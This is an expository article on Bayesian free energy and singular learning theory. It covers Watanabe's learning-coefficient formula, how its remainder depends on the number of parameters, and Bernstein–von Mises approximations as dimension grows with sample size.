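# Bayesian free energy when parameters outnumber data points

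## What does the fixed-dimension free energy formula say?

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. Bayesian statisticians give each setting a weight before seeing the data and revise the weights afterwards. The model's free energy is minus the logarithm of the average probability that its settings give to the observed data, using the initial weights. Of two models for the same data, the one with the lower free energy predicted the data better, so statisticians use free energy to choose between models. Sumio Watanabe worked out how free energy grows with the amount of data when the number of parameters stays fixed. His formula is the central result of singular learning theory, which studies models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings produce the same distribution.

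### Evidence, free energy and prediction

Write w for a list of d real parameters and p(x|w) for the probability of a data point x under w. The weights given in advance form the prior, φ(w). The data X_1, …, X_n come independently from an unknown true distribution q(x). The empirical loss L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(X_i|w) is the average surprise of the data under w, so the likelihood of the whole sample is exp(−nL_n(w)). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to a total of one, which gives the posterior. The rescaling constant is the evidence, or marginal likelihood, and the free energy is its negative logarithm (natural logarithms throughout, so the unit is the nat):

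Z_n = ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,  F_n = −log Z_n.

Suppose a coin has an unknown chance w of heads, with a uniform prior on w. For one particular sequence of 100 tosses with 50 heads, the free energy is 71.40 nats. The best setting, w = ½, gives that sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is a negative log probability of 69.31 nats. The difference of 2.08 nats is the excess free energy, which arises because w is not known in advance.

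Free energy also measures prediction. The probability of n + 1 data points is the probability of the first n times the predictive probability of the next one, so F_{n+1} − F_n is the log loss on point n + 1. Averaging over data sets gives

E[G_n] = E[F_{n+1}] − E[F_n],

where G_n, the generalization loss, is the expected log loss on a fresh data point. Subtracting the entropy of q, which no model can reduce, leaves the generalization error: the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the usual measure of mismatch between distributions) from the truth to the prediction. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, states the identity for every positive n. It involves no limit and no relation between d and n, so it remains true when parameters outnumber data. The two quantities still rank models differently, because F_n adds up the losses on all predictions from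 the first data point onwards and G_n concerns only the next one.

### The regular case and BIC

Let L(w) be the expected loss under q, let w_0 minimise it, and let K(w) = L(w) − L(w_0) be the excess loss. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) calls the truth regular for the model if w_0 is unique and the matrix J of second derivatives of L at w_0 is positive definite, and singular otherwise. When the model contains the truth exactly (realizability), J is the Fisher information matrix.

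In the regular case the excess loss near w_0 is a bowl, K(w) ≈ ½(w − w_0)ᵀJ(w − w_0). Leave out sampling noise for a moment by putting L in place of L_n. The evidence then reduces, apart from the factor exp(−nL(w_0)), to a Gaussian integral:

∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ φ(w_0) (2π/n)^(d/2) (det J)^(−1/2).

Minus its logarithm is (d/2) log n, plus the terms −(d/2) log 2π + ½ log det J − log φ(w_0), which do not change with n. Sampling noise shifts the centre of the Gaussian and adds a random term that stays bounded as n grows. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains the result geometrically. The posterior concentrates in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2), whose prior volume is about n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that volume is about (d/2) log n. Each parameter therefore adds ½ log n to the free energy. For the coin, ½ log 100 is 2.30 and the constant terms come to −0.23. Before rounding,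 their sum matches the 2.08 nats found above.

Drop the constants, put the maximum likelihood estimate ŵ in place of the unknown w_0, and the result is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz published in 1978:

F_n ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n.

Textbooks usually define BIC as twice this amount. The terms that BIC omits all depend on d, and omitting them is harmless only when d is fixed.

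### Singular models and the learning coefficient

A very small example is the network y = abx + noise, with one input, one hidden linear neuron and one output. If the true output is pure noise, the noise is unit Gaussian and the inputs are suitably scaled, the excess loss is K(a,b) = (ab)². Every point with a = 0 or b = 0 is optimal, because a zero weight on one side of the neuron makes the weight on the other side irrelevant. The optimal set is therefore a pair of crossing lines, and a bowl with a single minimum cannot approximate the loss near it. Larger networks have the same problem on a larger scale, as do mixture models, hidden Markov models and matrix factorizations.

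What replaces d/2 is a rate of volume growth. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, start from a plain question: how many parameters are almost as good as the best one? Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the settings with K(w) ≤ ε. A bowl in d dimensions gives an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so V(ε) shrinks like ε^(d/2). For analytic K in general,

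V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)  as ε → 0.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, called the real log canonical threshold in algebraic geometry, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (Watanabe, 2022) gives the same relation as a limit, λ = lim log V(ε)/log ε, and describes λ as a kind of volume dimension.

For (ab)² with a uniform prior on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, integration gives V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2. A regular model with two parameters has λ = 1 and m = 1. At ε = 0.0001, about 5.6% of the square is near-optimal for (ab)², compared with 0.008% for the regular case a² + b².

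The volumes are hard to integrate directly for larger examples, so the general method is to change coordinates. Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees coordinates u in which, on each piece, K is a product of powers u_j^(2k_j) and the prior (with the Jacobian of the change) is a positive function times a product of powers |u_j|^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and pieces, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one piece that attain it. The function (ab)² already has this form, with k = (1, 1) and h = (0, 0). Both coordinates give ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2. The table lists this function with an ordinary bowl, an example from Furman and Lau, and a small neural network that Watanabe resolves by hand in the 2012 paper.

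| Excess loss K | d/2 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (ab)² | 1 | ½ | 2 |
| a²b⁴ | 1 | ¼ | 1 |
| (ab + c)² + a²b⁴ | 3/2 | ¾ | 1 |

### Watanabe's formula and its conditions

The step from volume to free energy is short. In the integral of exp(−nK(w)) φ(w), settings with K(w) below about 1/n count almost in full and the rest are exponentially suppressed, so the integral is roughly V(1/n), or n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm and restoring the loss at the best parameter gives

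F_n = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1),

where O_p(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n → ∞. The hard part of the proof is the sampling noise, which behaves badly near singularities until one changes coordinates. If the model is regular, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula agrees with BIC up to the bounded remainder.

The theorem has several conditions:

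- The parameter set is compact, with a boundary cut out by analytic inequalities.
- The log-likelihood ratio log p(x|w_0)/p(x|w) is an analytic function of w, with enough finite moments.
- The prior is smooth and positive on the optimal set. Watanabe's 2012 version lets it vanish in places, but the vanishing can change λ. Jeffreys' prior is zero at singularities, and with it λ is at least d/2; with a positive prior λ is at most d/2.
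- Either the model contains the truth, or the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio is at most a constant times K(w). This second condition, relatively finite variance, holds automatically in realizable and in regular cases. It generally fails when the truth is both outside the model and singular for it, and the free energy then behaves differently.
- The dimension d is fixed. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, fix it in the first line of their statement of the hypotheses, before the model, the prior or the data.

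These hypotheses are ordinary for small models. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) verifies them for Gaussian noise around a polynomial function of the parameters on a compact set. The network y = abx is one such model if its inputs take finitely many fixed values.

The formula also holds locally. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced the local learning coefficient (LLC), a version of λ for deep learning that is computed in a small neighbourhood of one chosen parameter, such as the one where training ended. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives the matching expansion, in which the integral runs over that neighbourhood only and the local loss, λ and m replace the global ones. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) defines the global λ as the smallest local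 value over the optimal set. For a²b⁴, the LLC is ½ at points on the line a = 0 away from the origin, and ¼ along the line b = 0. All these points fit the truth equally well, but the posterior odds in favour of a neighbourhood on the second line grow like n^(1/4). When two neighbourhoods also differ in loss, the loss difference is multiplied by n and the difference in λ only by log n. A neighbourhood with higher loss but smaller λ can therefore hold most of the posterior at moderate n and lose it as n grows.

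### The slope at finite n, and three ways to take the limit

Since λ is a limit, it helps to have a quantity that exists at every sample size. The effective learning coefficient λ(n) is the slope of the expected excess free energy against log n. Between n and n + 1 the logarithm rises by about 1/n, so the generalization identity gives

λ(n) ≈ n (E[G_n] − L(w_0)),

which for a realizable model is n times the expected generalization error. Watanabe proves that at fixed d the expected generalization loss is L(w_0) + λ/n plus smaller terms, which amounts to saying that λ(n) tends to λ. (That needs its own proof. A bounded remainder in F_n could still have increments of order 1/n.)

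λ(n) can approach its limit slowly, even in a model with only two parameters. For (ab)², with sampling noise left out, λ(n) is close to ½ − 1/(log n + 2). This gives 0.35 at a hundred data points, 0.41 at ten thousand and 0.44 at a million, while the limit is 0.5.

With d fixed, λ and m are constants, log n eventually becomes much larger than the remainder, and the theorem applies. If d grows with n but n/d still goes to infinity, the amount of data per parameter keeps increasing. A formula of the same shape may still hold in this case if the remainder, which now depends on d, grows more slowly than the main term. If d grows in proportion to n or faster, the amount of data per parameter never increases, and the argument above doesn't apply because it assumes that the model stays fixed as n goes to infinity.

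The regular formula cannot hold unchanged in that last case. By Jensen's inequality, F_n is at most n times the average of L_n(w) over the prior. If a typical draw from the prior has a bounded loss per data point at every model size, the free energy grows no faster than n. But with d = n the regular penalty is (n/2) log n, which grows faster than any multiple of n. The terms that BIC drops as constants would have to cancel most of this penalty.

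A singular model might avoid this problem if its λ is small enough. For a network with one input, 100 hidden tanh neurons and one output, Kurumadani's bound gives λ = 5 when the true function is zero, which matches the known exact value. The network has 200 weights, so d/2 is 100. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) describes the dependence of λ on the size of the learning machine as unknown in general, so it is unclear how far such reductions extend. A small λ would also not be enough by itself. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the theorem puts no explicit bound on its remainder at any finite n, and that the arguments do not directly apply when d is much larger than n.

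Large networks often have more parameters than data points. Levine cites a construction by Zhang and colleagues in which a two-layer network with only 2n + D parameters fits any labelling of n points in D dimensions, and practical networks can be far larger. Watanabe's theorem ties λ to the free energy only as n goes to infinity with the network held fixed, so it is an open question whether λ describes the posterior of these large networks at their actual sample sizes.

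## How does the formula's error depend on the number of parameters?

For a fixed model, the O_p(1) remainder in Watanabe's formula stays bounded as n grows, but the bound differs between models and is usually larger for larger ones. The coin from the last section, after 100 tosses with half of them heads, had an excess free energy of ½ log 100 plus constant terms of about −0.23. Suppose instead that 10,000 different coins are tossed 100 times each, with a separate uniform prior for each coin, and that every coin comes up heads half the time. A data point is one toss of all the coins, so n is still 100 while d is 10,000. The evidence is a product over coins, so the free energy is a sum over coins. The leading term is therefore about 23,000 nats and the "constant" about −2,260. Error in the Gaussian approximation, which a later section covers, adds another 75 nats. All three numbers double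 if the number of coins doubles.

### The remainder in a regular model

For a regular model the expansion reads F_n = nL_n(w_0) + (d/2) log n + R_n, with

R_n = −(d/2) log 2π + ½ log det J − log φ(w_0) − T_n,

up to the error of the Gaussian approximation. The fit term T_n = n(L_n(w_0) − L_n(ŵ)) is the amount by which the fitted parameter beats the best one on the sample. If the model contains the truth, 2T_n follows roughly a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so T_n averages d/2. The log-determinant is a sum of d log-eigenvalues, and a prior that treats the parameters as independent gives another sum of d terms. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, write a similar expansion for neural networks, with a sum of log-eigenvalues of the loss's second-derivative matrix and the squared distance from the centre of the prior.

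These terms can partly cancel. Take a Gaussian prior with variance s² on each parameter and a w_0 that is itself a typical draw from it. Then −log φ(w_0) is about (d/2) log 2πs² + d/2, which removes both the 2π term and the average of T_n. What remains is

R_n ≈ −(d/2) log N_0,  N_0 = 1/(s² (det J)^(1/d)),

and the whole penalty is (d/2) log(n/N_0). LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, call N_0 the critical sample size. When the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean, N_0 is the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

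The remainder matters when log N_0 is a large fraction of log n. At n = 22,000, log n is 10. If s = 1 and the eigenvalues of J have a geometric mean of 0.01, then log N_0 is 4.6 and the remainder cancels 46% of the leading term. With a geometric mean of 0.0001, it cancels 92%. The ratio log N_0/log n does not contain d, so these percentages are the same for ten parameters and for ten million. More data reduces the ratio slowly, because ten times as much data adds only 2.3 to log n.

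Watanabe's *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* gives an exact result for a network with a random, frozen hidden layer. Only the H × N output weights are trained, where H is the number of hidden units and N is the number of outputs, and the true function is zero. The excess free energy then contains a log-determinant and the constant −HN/2, which is the average fit term. For the paper's example sizes, H = 10,000 and N = 100, this constant is −500,000 nats.

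Singular models have the same problem. In *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning*, Lin integrates exp(−nxy) over the square where x and y run from 0 to M, and gets (log n + 2 log M + 0.577)/n up to an exponentially small error. Under a uniform prior, such a pair of parameters adds log n − log log n to the free energy, plus a remainder that tends to 2 log M as n grows. For k independent pairs, all these terms are multiplied by k. With M = 10 and log n = 10, the two terms of Watanabe's formula total 7.7k and the remainder is 4.2k. The multiplicity here is k + 1, so even the log log n term grows in proportion to d.

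### What the proof holds fixed

*Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) outlines a proof in which the number of parameters, d, enters at the first step. This step discards all parameter values whose excess loss is above some fixed level a. The discarded values contribute at most e^(−na) to the integral, while the remaining values contribute a term of order n^(−λ). The discarded part is smaller only when na exceeds λ log n, which for a regular model means that n must be larger than a multiple of d log n.

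The last section's shortcut from volume to free energy makes a similar assumption. It replaces the integral with V(1/n), the prior probability of an excess loss below 1/n. For K = ½‖w‖² with d parameters and a unit Gaussian prior, the exact free energy is (d/2) log(1 + n), but −log V(1/n) is about (d/2) log n + log Γ(d/2 + 1). The extra term is zero for two parameters but 37,600 nats for 10,000. The posterior's typical excess loss is about d/(2n), so the volume should be measured at a level that moves further from 1/n as d grows.

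The second step is resolution of singularities, the change of coordinates that turns the loss into products of powers. Kurumadani states the theorem for a single analytic function near a point of d-dimensional space, and each product comes with a factor that never vanishes. The theorem puts no limit on how small the neighbourhood of that point is, how many charts (pieces with their own coordinates) cover the optimal set, or how close the non-vanishing factor comes to zero. Adding a parameter gives a new loss function on a new space, so one has to apply the theorem again from the start.

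The exponents can also enlarge the constant. In another of Lin's integrals, one coordinate has exponent λ and two others have exponent 1. For λ below 1, the integral behaves like n^(−λ) Γ(λ)/(1 − λ)², and the constant diverges as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.99, the constant contributes −9.2 nats to the free energy, which is about the size of log n at n = 10,000. Adding a parameter can introduce an exponent arbitrarily close to the smallest one.

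In the third step, the sampling noise becomes a Gaussian process on the resolved optimal set. The proof requires this process to be tight, which roughly means that its size stays bounded in probability as n grows. For a regular model, the process produces the fit term T_n, which is about d/2 in size and stays bounded as n grows.

### Directions that the data cannot yet resolve

The effective coefficient λ(n) can be far below λ even in a regular model. Let r directions be strongly constrained and the other d − r very weakly:

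K(w) = ½(Σ w_i² over r directions + ε Σ w_i² over the other d − r).

With a unit Gaussian prior the integral splits into one-dimensional factors, and

−log ∫ exp(−nK) φ dw = (r/2) log(1 + n) + ((d − r)/2) log(1 + nε).

This is also the exact expected excess free energy, noise included, of a model in which each data point is a noisy reading of every w_i and the true values come from the prior. The noise variance is 1 for the strong directions and 1/ε for the weak ones. Differentiating with respect to log n gives

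λ(n) = (r/2) · n/(1 + n) + ((d − r)/2) · nε/(1 + nε).

A weak direction therefore adds almost nothing until n is comparable to 1/ε. For r = 10, d = 10,000 and ε = 10⁻⁹, the learning coefficient λ is 5,000.

| n | λ(n) | Exact penalty (nats) | λ log n (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 5.5 | 58 | 57,565 |
| 10⁶ | 10 | 74 | 69,078 |
| 10⁹ | 2,503 | 3,566 | 103,616 |
| 10¹¹ | 4,951 | 23,179 | 126,642 |

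At a million data points, the remainder is −69,004 nats and cancels nearly all of the leading term, λ log n. At 10¹¹ data points, the slope is within 1% of its limit, but the penalty is still only 18% of λ log n because the remainder has levelled off near −103,500 nats.

LaMont and Wiggins's learning capacity is closely related to λ(n), but uses a second derivative of the free energy. Both have the same limit. For a Gaussian model, each parameter contributes ½/(1 + N_0/n)² to the learning capacity, which rises toward ½ even more sharply than its contribution to λ(n). In the example above, the total at n = 10⁶ is 5.005. Chen and colleagues estimated the learning capacity of trained networks from cross-validated test losses and found that it was between 0.04% and 1.9% of the number of weights and rose with n.

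Scientific models with many parameters often have directions like the one with ε = 10⁻⁹. According to *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021), the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix span an enormous range in these models, and measuring every parameter could take an astronomically long time. In *Far from Asymptopia*, Abbott and Machta (2022) fitted sums of decaying exponentials, with 1 to 26 unknown decay rates, to the same 26 observation times. Under a prior chosen to maximise the information gained, the data carried essentially the same information for every version with more than three parameters. They conclude that the amount of data needed to reach the asymptotic limit grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

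The exponential arises because the widths of the weak directions in such models are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. Suppose each width is a third of the one before, so that each eigenvalue is a ninth of the one before. The 26th direction then starts to matter only at about 10²⁵ data points. At n = 10⁶, λ(n) is about 3, whether the model has 26 parameters or 26,000. In this range of n, λ(n) grows in proportion to log n and the penalty in proportion to (log n)².

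### When λ(n) starts too high

Singularities can produce the opposite error. Consider one parameter with

K(w) = w⁴/(w² + δ²)

and a flat prior on the interval from −1 to 1. Far from zero, where |w| is much larger than δ, K is close to w², the loss of a regular parameter. Within δ of zero it is close to w⁴/δ². While n is well below 1/δ² the posterior is much wider than δ, so λ(n) is near ½. Once n is well above 1/δ² the posterior fits inside the flat bottom, and λ(n) falls to the true learning coefficient λ = ¼. For δ = 0.001 and no sampling noise, λ(n) is 0.49 at n = 10⁴, 0.36 at 10⁶ and 0.26 at 10⁸. With d independent parameters of this kind the gap between λ(n) and λ is d times as large.

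As a function of δ, the learning coefficient jumps. It is ¼ for every δ > 0 and ½ at δ = 0, although the losses differ by at most δ². This family is somewhat artificial, because it is not analytic in w and δ together. But with three parameters a polynomial is enough. Phong and Sturm, in *Algebraic estimates, stability of local zeta functions, and uniform estimates*, quote an example of Varchenko's:

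(x_1⁴ + εx_1² + x_2² + x_3²)² + x_1^(4p) + x_2^(4p) + x_3^(4p).

The function is non-negative and could serve as an excess loss. Its λ is ⅝ at ε = 0, ¾ for any small positive ε, and close to ½ for any small negative ε if p is large. By a theorem of Karpushkin, small analytic perturbations cannot cause such a drop when there are only two real variables, so the drop here depends on the third parameter. The real version of λ can drop suddenly because, unlike the complex version, it is not lower semicontinuous (Jaudon, 2026, *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*). By a scaling argument, a negative ε starts to affect λ(n) in Varchenko's example only near n = 1/ε⁴ data points, which is 10⁸ for ε = −0.01.

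### The order of the limits

In the two-scale model, if the weak curvature shrinks as the model grows, the behaviour of λ(n) for large n and d depends on how n and d grow together. For example, with ε = 1/d² and r = 10, λ(n) tends to d/2 as n goes to infinity with d fixed. As d goes to infinity with n fixed, the weak directions contribute about n/(2d), which vanishes, and λ(n) tends to a value that is close to 5 for large n. If n = d, the limit is 5.5, and if n = d², λ(n) grows like d/4. Watanabe similarly concludes in *A Statistical Difference* that the behaviour of wide networks depends on how one takes the infinite-width limit.

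A theorem covering such joint limits would have to replace O_p(1) with an explicit bound B(n, d) that is small compared with λ log n along the chosen path. This requires controlling the prior volume V at the excess losses the posterior reaches, which are of order λ(n)/n, and not only as the loss level goes to zero. A proof that used resolution of singularities would also have to bound the number of charts, the non-vanishing factors in them, and the gaps between the smallest exponent and the next ones. Any proof would also need a bound on the noise process that shows explicitly how it grows with d.

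One half of the volume estimate already exists in a form that holds at every loss level. Chebyshev's inequality, which Phong and Sturm use for this purpose, gives

V(ε) ≤ ε^s ∫ K(w)^(−s) φ(w) dw  for every s < λ,

where ε again stands for the loss level. All the dependence on the model has moved into the integral. In the two-scale example with 10,000 parameters, once s is close to λ the integral contains a factor of about e^103,500, the same 103,500 nats that the remainder reached above. The inequality is true there but gives no useful information at realistic n. A uniform theorem would need a class of models in which that integral stays under control as d grows, together with a matching lower bound on the volume.

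## How fast can the dimension grow before the posterior stops being Gaussian?

The (d/2) log n in the regular formula comes from treating the posterior as a Gaussian. For a fixed regular model, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem justifies this. If d grows with n, the theorem eventually fails, and the point at which it fails depends on the model. (The next section takes up the separate question of when the evidence is still accurate.)

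### The theorem for a fixed model

Suppose that a regular model contains the truth w_0 and that the prior density is continuous and positive there. Let ŵ be the maximum likelihood estimate and J the Fisher information matrix. Then, as n grows,

posterior ≈ N(ŵ, (nJ)^(−1))

in total variation, with probability tending to one over data sets. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set. For the coin with 50 heads in 100 tosses, the theorem's Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the exact posterior has 0.0493.

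Over repeated data sets, ŵ varies around w_0 with the same covariance (nJ)^(−1) as the posterior. A 95% credible set, meaning a set with 95% posterior probability, therefore contains w_0 in about 95% of data sets. Katsevich (2024), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, says the theorem is important because this coverage justifies Bayesian error bars from a frequentist point of view. The limit also doesn't depend on the prior.

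The posterior has to match this particular Gaussian, even if it is already Gaussian. In the last section's two-scale model, the posterior is exactly Gaussian at every n. At a million data points, the theorem gives a variance of 1,000 for a weak direction, but the posterior variance is 0.999 because nearly all the information about that direction still comes from the prior.

### From d⁴ to d²

Subhashis Ghosal proved a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for linear regression in 1999, assuming d⁴ log d/n → 0, where d is the dimension and n is the sample size. In 2000 he proved a version for exponential families, assuming d³/n → 0. Panov and Spokoiny recount both results in *Finite Sample Bernstein – von Mises Theorem for Semiparametric Problems* (2014).

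*Bernstein – von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension* (Spokoiny, 2018) gives explicit error bounds for a single finite sample and allows the model to be wrong. It assumes that the noise in the first two derivatives of the log-likelihood has exponential moments, that the expected log-likelihood keeps decreasing with distance from w_0, and that its curvature changes slowly near w_0. The proof compares the log-likelihood with a quadratic on a region that holds nearly all of the posterior. In units of posterior standard deviations, this region has a radius of order √d, because draws from a d-dimensional Gaussian typically lie that far from its centre. For independent data, the curvature changes across the region by a relative amount of about √(d/n). The error in the gradient is then about √d · √(d/n) = d/√n, and the error in the log-likelihood is about d · √(d/n) = √(d³/n).

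The Fisher expansion approximates ŵ − w_0 by a linear function of the gradient at w_0. Whether it holds depends on the gradient error, and it requires d²/n to be small. Spokoiny's proof that the posterior is approximately Gaussian uses the log-likelihood itself and requires d³/n to be small. Spokoiny justifies ellipsoids built from the posterior covariance matrix only when d⁴/n is small, because the errors in d directions add up. If the model is correct, computing the Fisher information at the posterior mean avoids this stricter condition.

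Earlier work had shown that the maximum likelihood estimate in exponential families is asymptotically Gaussian once d²/n → 0, so the Bayesian condition looked stricter than necessary. Katsevich removed the discrepancy for generalized linear models (such as logistic and Poisson regression) and for counts over d + 1 categories. Up to a constant and smaller terms, including the effect of the prior, her bound is

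TV(posterior, N(ŵ, (nJ)^(−1))) ≤ δ · d/√n

with high probability. The model-dependent factor δ is the largest third derivative of the expected loss near w_0, taken over all directions, after rescaling each direction to have a second derivative of one.

The proof adds up the errors from discarding the prior, from using the Laplace approximation (a Gaussian centred at the mode with the curvature found there), and from replacing that curvature by J. Since ŵ is about √(d/n) away from w_0, this last step can make each of the d variances wrong by that relative amount, and together these errors contribute √d · √(d/n) = d/√n.

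The factor δ can itself grow with d. For logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, Katsevich bounds δ by a constant, so d²/n → 0 is enough. For counts over categories, δ is 1/√θ_min, where θ_min is the smallest category probability. Since θ_min is at most 1/(d + 1), the theorem requires n to be much larger than d³ even when all categories are equally likely. In Katsevich's example of the loss ½‖w‖² + |w_1 + … + w_d|³/6, δ is d^(3/2), so the bound is small only when n is much larger than d⁵.

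| What is approximated | Model | What must be small |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Linear regression (Ghosal, 1999) | d⁴ log d/n |
| Posterior | Exponential families (Ghosal, 2000) | d³/n |
| Maximum likelihood estimate, by the Fisher expansion | Smooth model, independent data | d²/n |
| Posterior | Smooth model, independent data | d³/n |
| Ellipsoids from the posterior covariance | Smooth model, independent data | d⁴/n |
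| Posterior | Logistic regression, Gaussian inputs | d²/n |
| Posterior | Counts over d + 1 categories | d²/(nθ_min) |

### A model that fails at d ≈ n^(1/3)

Panov and Spokoiny constructed a model for which d³/n has to be small. They divide n Poisson counts into d equal groups, give each group its own rate with an exponential prior, and estimate the average log rate. The true rates all equal 1/d, so the n/d counts in a group have an expected total of n/d². If d³/n → 0, the posterior of the average is Gaussian around its maximum likelihood estimate. If d³/n stays constant at β², the posterior is centred β/2 standard deviations away from the estimate, and this gap grows if d³/n grows.

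Their simulation with d = 10,000 and β = 1 corresponds to n = 10¹², with each group total about 10,000. For one group, the log-rate has a posterior standard deviation of 0.01. The prior moves the posterior mean up by 0.0001 and skewness moves it down by 0.00005, so the net shift is 0.00005, or 0.005 standard deviations. Averaging over 10,000 groups divides the standard deviation by 100 but doesn't change the size of the shift, which is now half a standard deviation.

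Under a prior that is flat in the log-rates, which has no upward effect, the posterior mean is half a standard deviation below the maximum likelihood estimate. The posterior means under the two priors still differ by a whole standard deviation after 10¹² observations. In this example the maximum likelihood estimate is too low by half a standard deviation on average. The exponential prior therefore happens to centre the credible interval on the truth, while under the flat prior a nominal 95% interval covers the truth in about 83% of data sets.

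This failure is compatible with Katsevich's theorem because δ is not bounded here. Each group has so few counts that a direct calculation gives δ = d. At n = d³ the theorem's bound is then d²/√n = √d, which gives no information because a total variation distance never exceeds one. If δ were bounded, the theorem would exclude the failure, since Poisson regression on group membership is a generalized linear model and closeness in total variation for the whole posterior implies closeness for the average. With the rates fixed at one, the gap would be d/(2√n) standard deviations, and the failure would move to d ≈ √n.

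### How skewness produces the error

Both thresholds come from the third derivative of the log-posterior. Choose coordinates x in which the mode is at zero and the posterior's curvature there is the identity matrix. Then minus the log-posterior is

constant + ½‖x‖² + (1/6) Σ T_ijk x_i x_j x_k + …

For a fixed model, the entries of T are of order 1/√n: summing over the data gives a factor n, and rescaling three coordinates gives n^(−3/2). Near the mode, the posterior density is roughly the Gaussian density times 1 minus the cubic term. The cubic term changes sign when x does, so it moves probability from one side of the mode to the other. Katsevich (2023), in *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, proves that the total variation distance to the Laplace approximation is

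L = (1/12) E|Σ T_ijk Z_i Z_j Z_k|, with Z a standard Gaussian vector,

up to a remainder of order d²/n if the rescaled third and fourth derivatives are bounded.

A crude bound on L assumes that Z always points in the worst direction. Let ‖T‖ be the largest value of the cubic sum on vectors of length one. Since Z has length about √d, the cubic sum is at most about d^(3/2)‖T‖, which leads to the old condition on d³/n. But a random vector in many dimensions rarely points in the worst direction. The exact mean square of the cubic sum is

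6 Σ T_ijk² + 9 Σ_i (Σ_j T_ijj)²,

which is at most 15d²‖T‖². So L is at most of order d‖T‖, or d/√n.

If the parameters are independent, only the entries T_iii are nonzero. When these all have size t, the mean square is 15dt² and L grows like t√d. For 10,000 coins that each come up heads 20% of the time, t is 3/√n. After a million tosses of every coin, L is about 0.08, so the posterior is close to Gaussian even though d² is a hundred times n. For the Poisson groups, t is d/√n, so L grows like √(d³/n), which gives the n^(1/3) threshold.

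In logistic regression, every data point involves all the coordinates. If x_1 runs along the true coefficient vector, the cubic contains a term x_1x_j² for each of the other d − 1 coordinates. These terms all have the same sign and x_j² averages one, so they add up and move the posterior mean away from the mode along x_1. Katsevich (2024), in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*, derives a formula for this shift when the log-likelihood is replaced by its expectation. For a true vector of length one, the formula gives a shift of about 0.4d/√n standard deviations.

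For this idealised posterior, Katsevich also proved that the total variation error is at least a constant times d/√n when d/√n is small. For the posterior from actual data, she proved that the remainder is small but computed the leading term L only by simulation, using 20 data sets at each size. With n = 2d², L did not approach zero. With n = d^2.5, it fell like d^(−0.28), close to the predicted d^(−0.25). The Laplace approximation therefore needs d² ≪ n in general. A matching lower bound for the Gaussian in the Bernstein–von Mises theorem is still open, because the error from replacing the curvature by J has the same order as the skewness and might offset it.

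The error is smaller for sets that are symmetric about the mode, such as ellipsoids centred there, because the cubic term cancels. Katsevich obtains an error of order d²/n for these sets. For d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, that is 0.01 compared with 0.1, ignoring constants.

### Linear regression with Gaussian noise

In linear regression with Gaussian noise of known variance, the log-likelihood is quadratic and T is zero, so the prior is the only source of error in the Bernstein–von Mises approximation. If the prior is Gaussian, the posterior is exactly Gaussian for every d and n, including d > n. Katsevich notes that earlier work proved the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for this model under d ≪ n and suitable conditions on the prior.

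Even so, the coverage can be wrong. Suppose each of 100 data points contains one noisy reading of each of 10,000 unknown means, with unit noise variance. The prior on each mean is a standard Gaussian, and the true means all equal 2. The prior pulls each posterior mean toward zero by 0.02 on average, which is small compared with the posterior standard deviation of 0.0995. A 95% interval for any one mean still covers the truth in about 95% of data sets.

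A ball around the posterior mean that holds 95% of the posterior does much worse, containing the truth in about a third of data sets. The 10,000 small pulls add 3.9 to the average squared distance between the ball's centre and the truth, while the squared distance from the centre has a standard deviation of only 1.4 under the posterior.

In an infinite-dimensional example that David Freedman published in 1999, the posterior of a single functional of the parameter converges to a Gaussian, but its credible intervals differ from confidence intervals. Iain Johnstone gave conditions for Gaussian models in 2010, and Panov and Spokoiny note that their condition on Gaussian priors coincides with one of his. That condition requires the prior to be nearly flat wherever the posterior has most of its probability. The prior in the earlier example with 10,000 directions is far from flat there, because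 its small effects in each direction add up.

### As many parameters as data points, and singular models

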